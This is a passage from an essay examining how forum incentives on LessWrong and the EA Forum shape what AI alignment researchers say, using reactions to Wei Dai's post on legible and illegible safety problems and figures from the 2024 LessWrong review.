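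He had apparently been acting on this argument before he could state it. He had felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. The explanation came to him one morning when he woke up. As with the students who analysed their taste in jam, though, the reasons he found may not have caused the feeling.

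The post criticised work that many LessWrong readers do, yet it received more than 200 karma there, and a moderator curated it and asked people who work on legible problems for more pushback. This is evidence against the idea that writers must flatter the forum to succeed on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the post didn't challenge the belief that AI is dangerous, and the writer had a long-established reputation.

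Wei Dai did adapt the post to his readers in one respect, by leaving out examples of illegible problems. He expected most people to misunderstand them or dismiss them as not real problems. Several readers asked for examples. One said the post made him think of "navel-gazers" defending navel-gazing, and suspected that people had neglected many such problems for good reason. Wei Dai then published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the problems he had in mind. Anticipating his readers' reactions had led him to withhold specifics that he provided once they asked.

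The most common objection was that leaders might deploy dangerous systems even when the problems are obvious. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When another reader made a related point, Wei Dai replied that the argument still worked if one replaced "legible" problems with those "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning likely to stop a release.

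That reply could be a sensible clarification or a case of bolstering. It keeps the logic of the argument but narrows its scope. If very few problems would stop a release, very little safety work has the downside he described. To find out whether he was clarifying or bolstering, a critic could ask him to name the projects he now thought harmless.

At least one reader, who had recently been thinking about how to protect against the use of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, reported caring slightly less about that work after reading the post. The reader may have learned something from the argument or moved towards the view of a respected author whose post was doing well. It's unclear from the comment which happened, and the reader might not know either.

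The votes and the comments also gave different impressions of what readers thought. On the EA Forum, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* received 78 karma and, by one count, six votes that agreed with it and none that disagreed. The LessWrong comments contained plenty of disagreement. Six votes are too few to rule out a large minority who disagreed. If 80% of voters agreed, six out of six would agree about 26% of the time, and if only 60% agreed, it would still happen about 5% of the time.

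### Judging posts a year later

LessWrong also asks users to look back at posts from the previous year. A member of the site's team announced the review of 2024 posts in *Are we full of bullshit?*, explaining that users need to check whether the posts that excited them still make sense. The team member also noted that machine learning experiments are fairly easy to repeat, but that it isn't clear how much they reveal about the bigger questions behind them, such as whether AI will kill everyone.

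The review could make researchers more careful, because they know that somebody may reassess their claims after the excitement has passed. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives these figures:

| Stage of the review | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4% |
| Chosen for display among the year's best | 50 | 1% |

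The expert in the reputation example did better by conforming unless the truth had about a 71% chance of coming out. A LessWrong post is much less likely than that to get a full review, although popular posts have a better chance, and readers may find mistakes without one.

The review also measures what users think after a year, which doesn't establish who was right. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and the site gave more weight to voters with more karma. LessWrong says people can also bet on which posts will do well in the review. Those bets reward people for predicting the community's opinion, whether or not it is correct.

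One reader argued that the review looks for good posts when it should be trying to prove popular posts wrong, and suggested a separate contest for the worst ones. Another pointed out that a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps it qualify. The critic might do better to say nothing and hope that nobody else reviews it.

But LessWrong does reward some criticism. When it displays the winning posts, it shows critical reviews that got at least 10 karma next to them. For example, a well-known post on AI control appears with a reply that disagrees with it. The organiser of the 2024 review also thanked the reviewer users had disagreed with most, and said at least one of his reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote.

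Some authors reviewed their own posts, which gives them a socially acceptable occasion to admit a mistake. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* says that ideally authors would fix notable errors, but acknowledges that people often disagree about what counts as one. An author who is bolstering can take advantage of that by presenting a factual mistake as a difference of opinion.

### Public comments and private beliefs

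All this evidence concerns what people do on the forums, and their private beliefs may differ. Suppose 100 researchers read a post, and 60 agree with it while 40 disagree. If one in five of those who agree leaves a comment, but only one in twenty of those who disagree does, the post gets 12 friendly comments and 2 critical ones. Only about 14% of the comments are then critical, although 40% of the readers disagree.

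Comments can also be more critical than the readership as a whole, because people who agree may just upvote. Suppose 60 readers agree with a post and 40 disagree. If one in twenty of those who agree comments and one in five of those who disagree does, the post gets 3 friendly comments and 8 critical ones, so 73% of the comments are critical. An author who tries to please her commenters would then move away from what most of her readers think.

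Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers post views they don't hold, or keep quiet about views they do. A forum could ask a random sample of readers for their private opinion of a post and compare the answers with the public comments. It could also ask authors to record how confident they are before they show anyone a draft, then ask them again in private after the comments arrive. If an author's public confidence fell but her private confidence didn't, she would be conforming. If both fell after someone found a flaw in her experiment, the comments would probably have improved her judgment.
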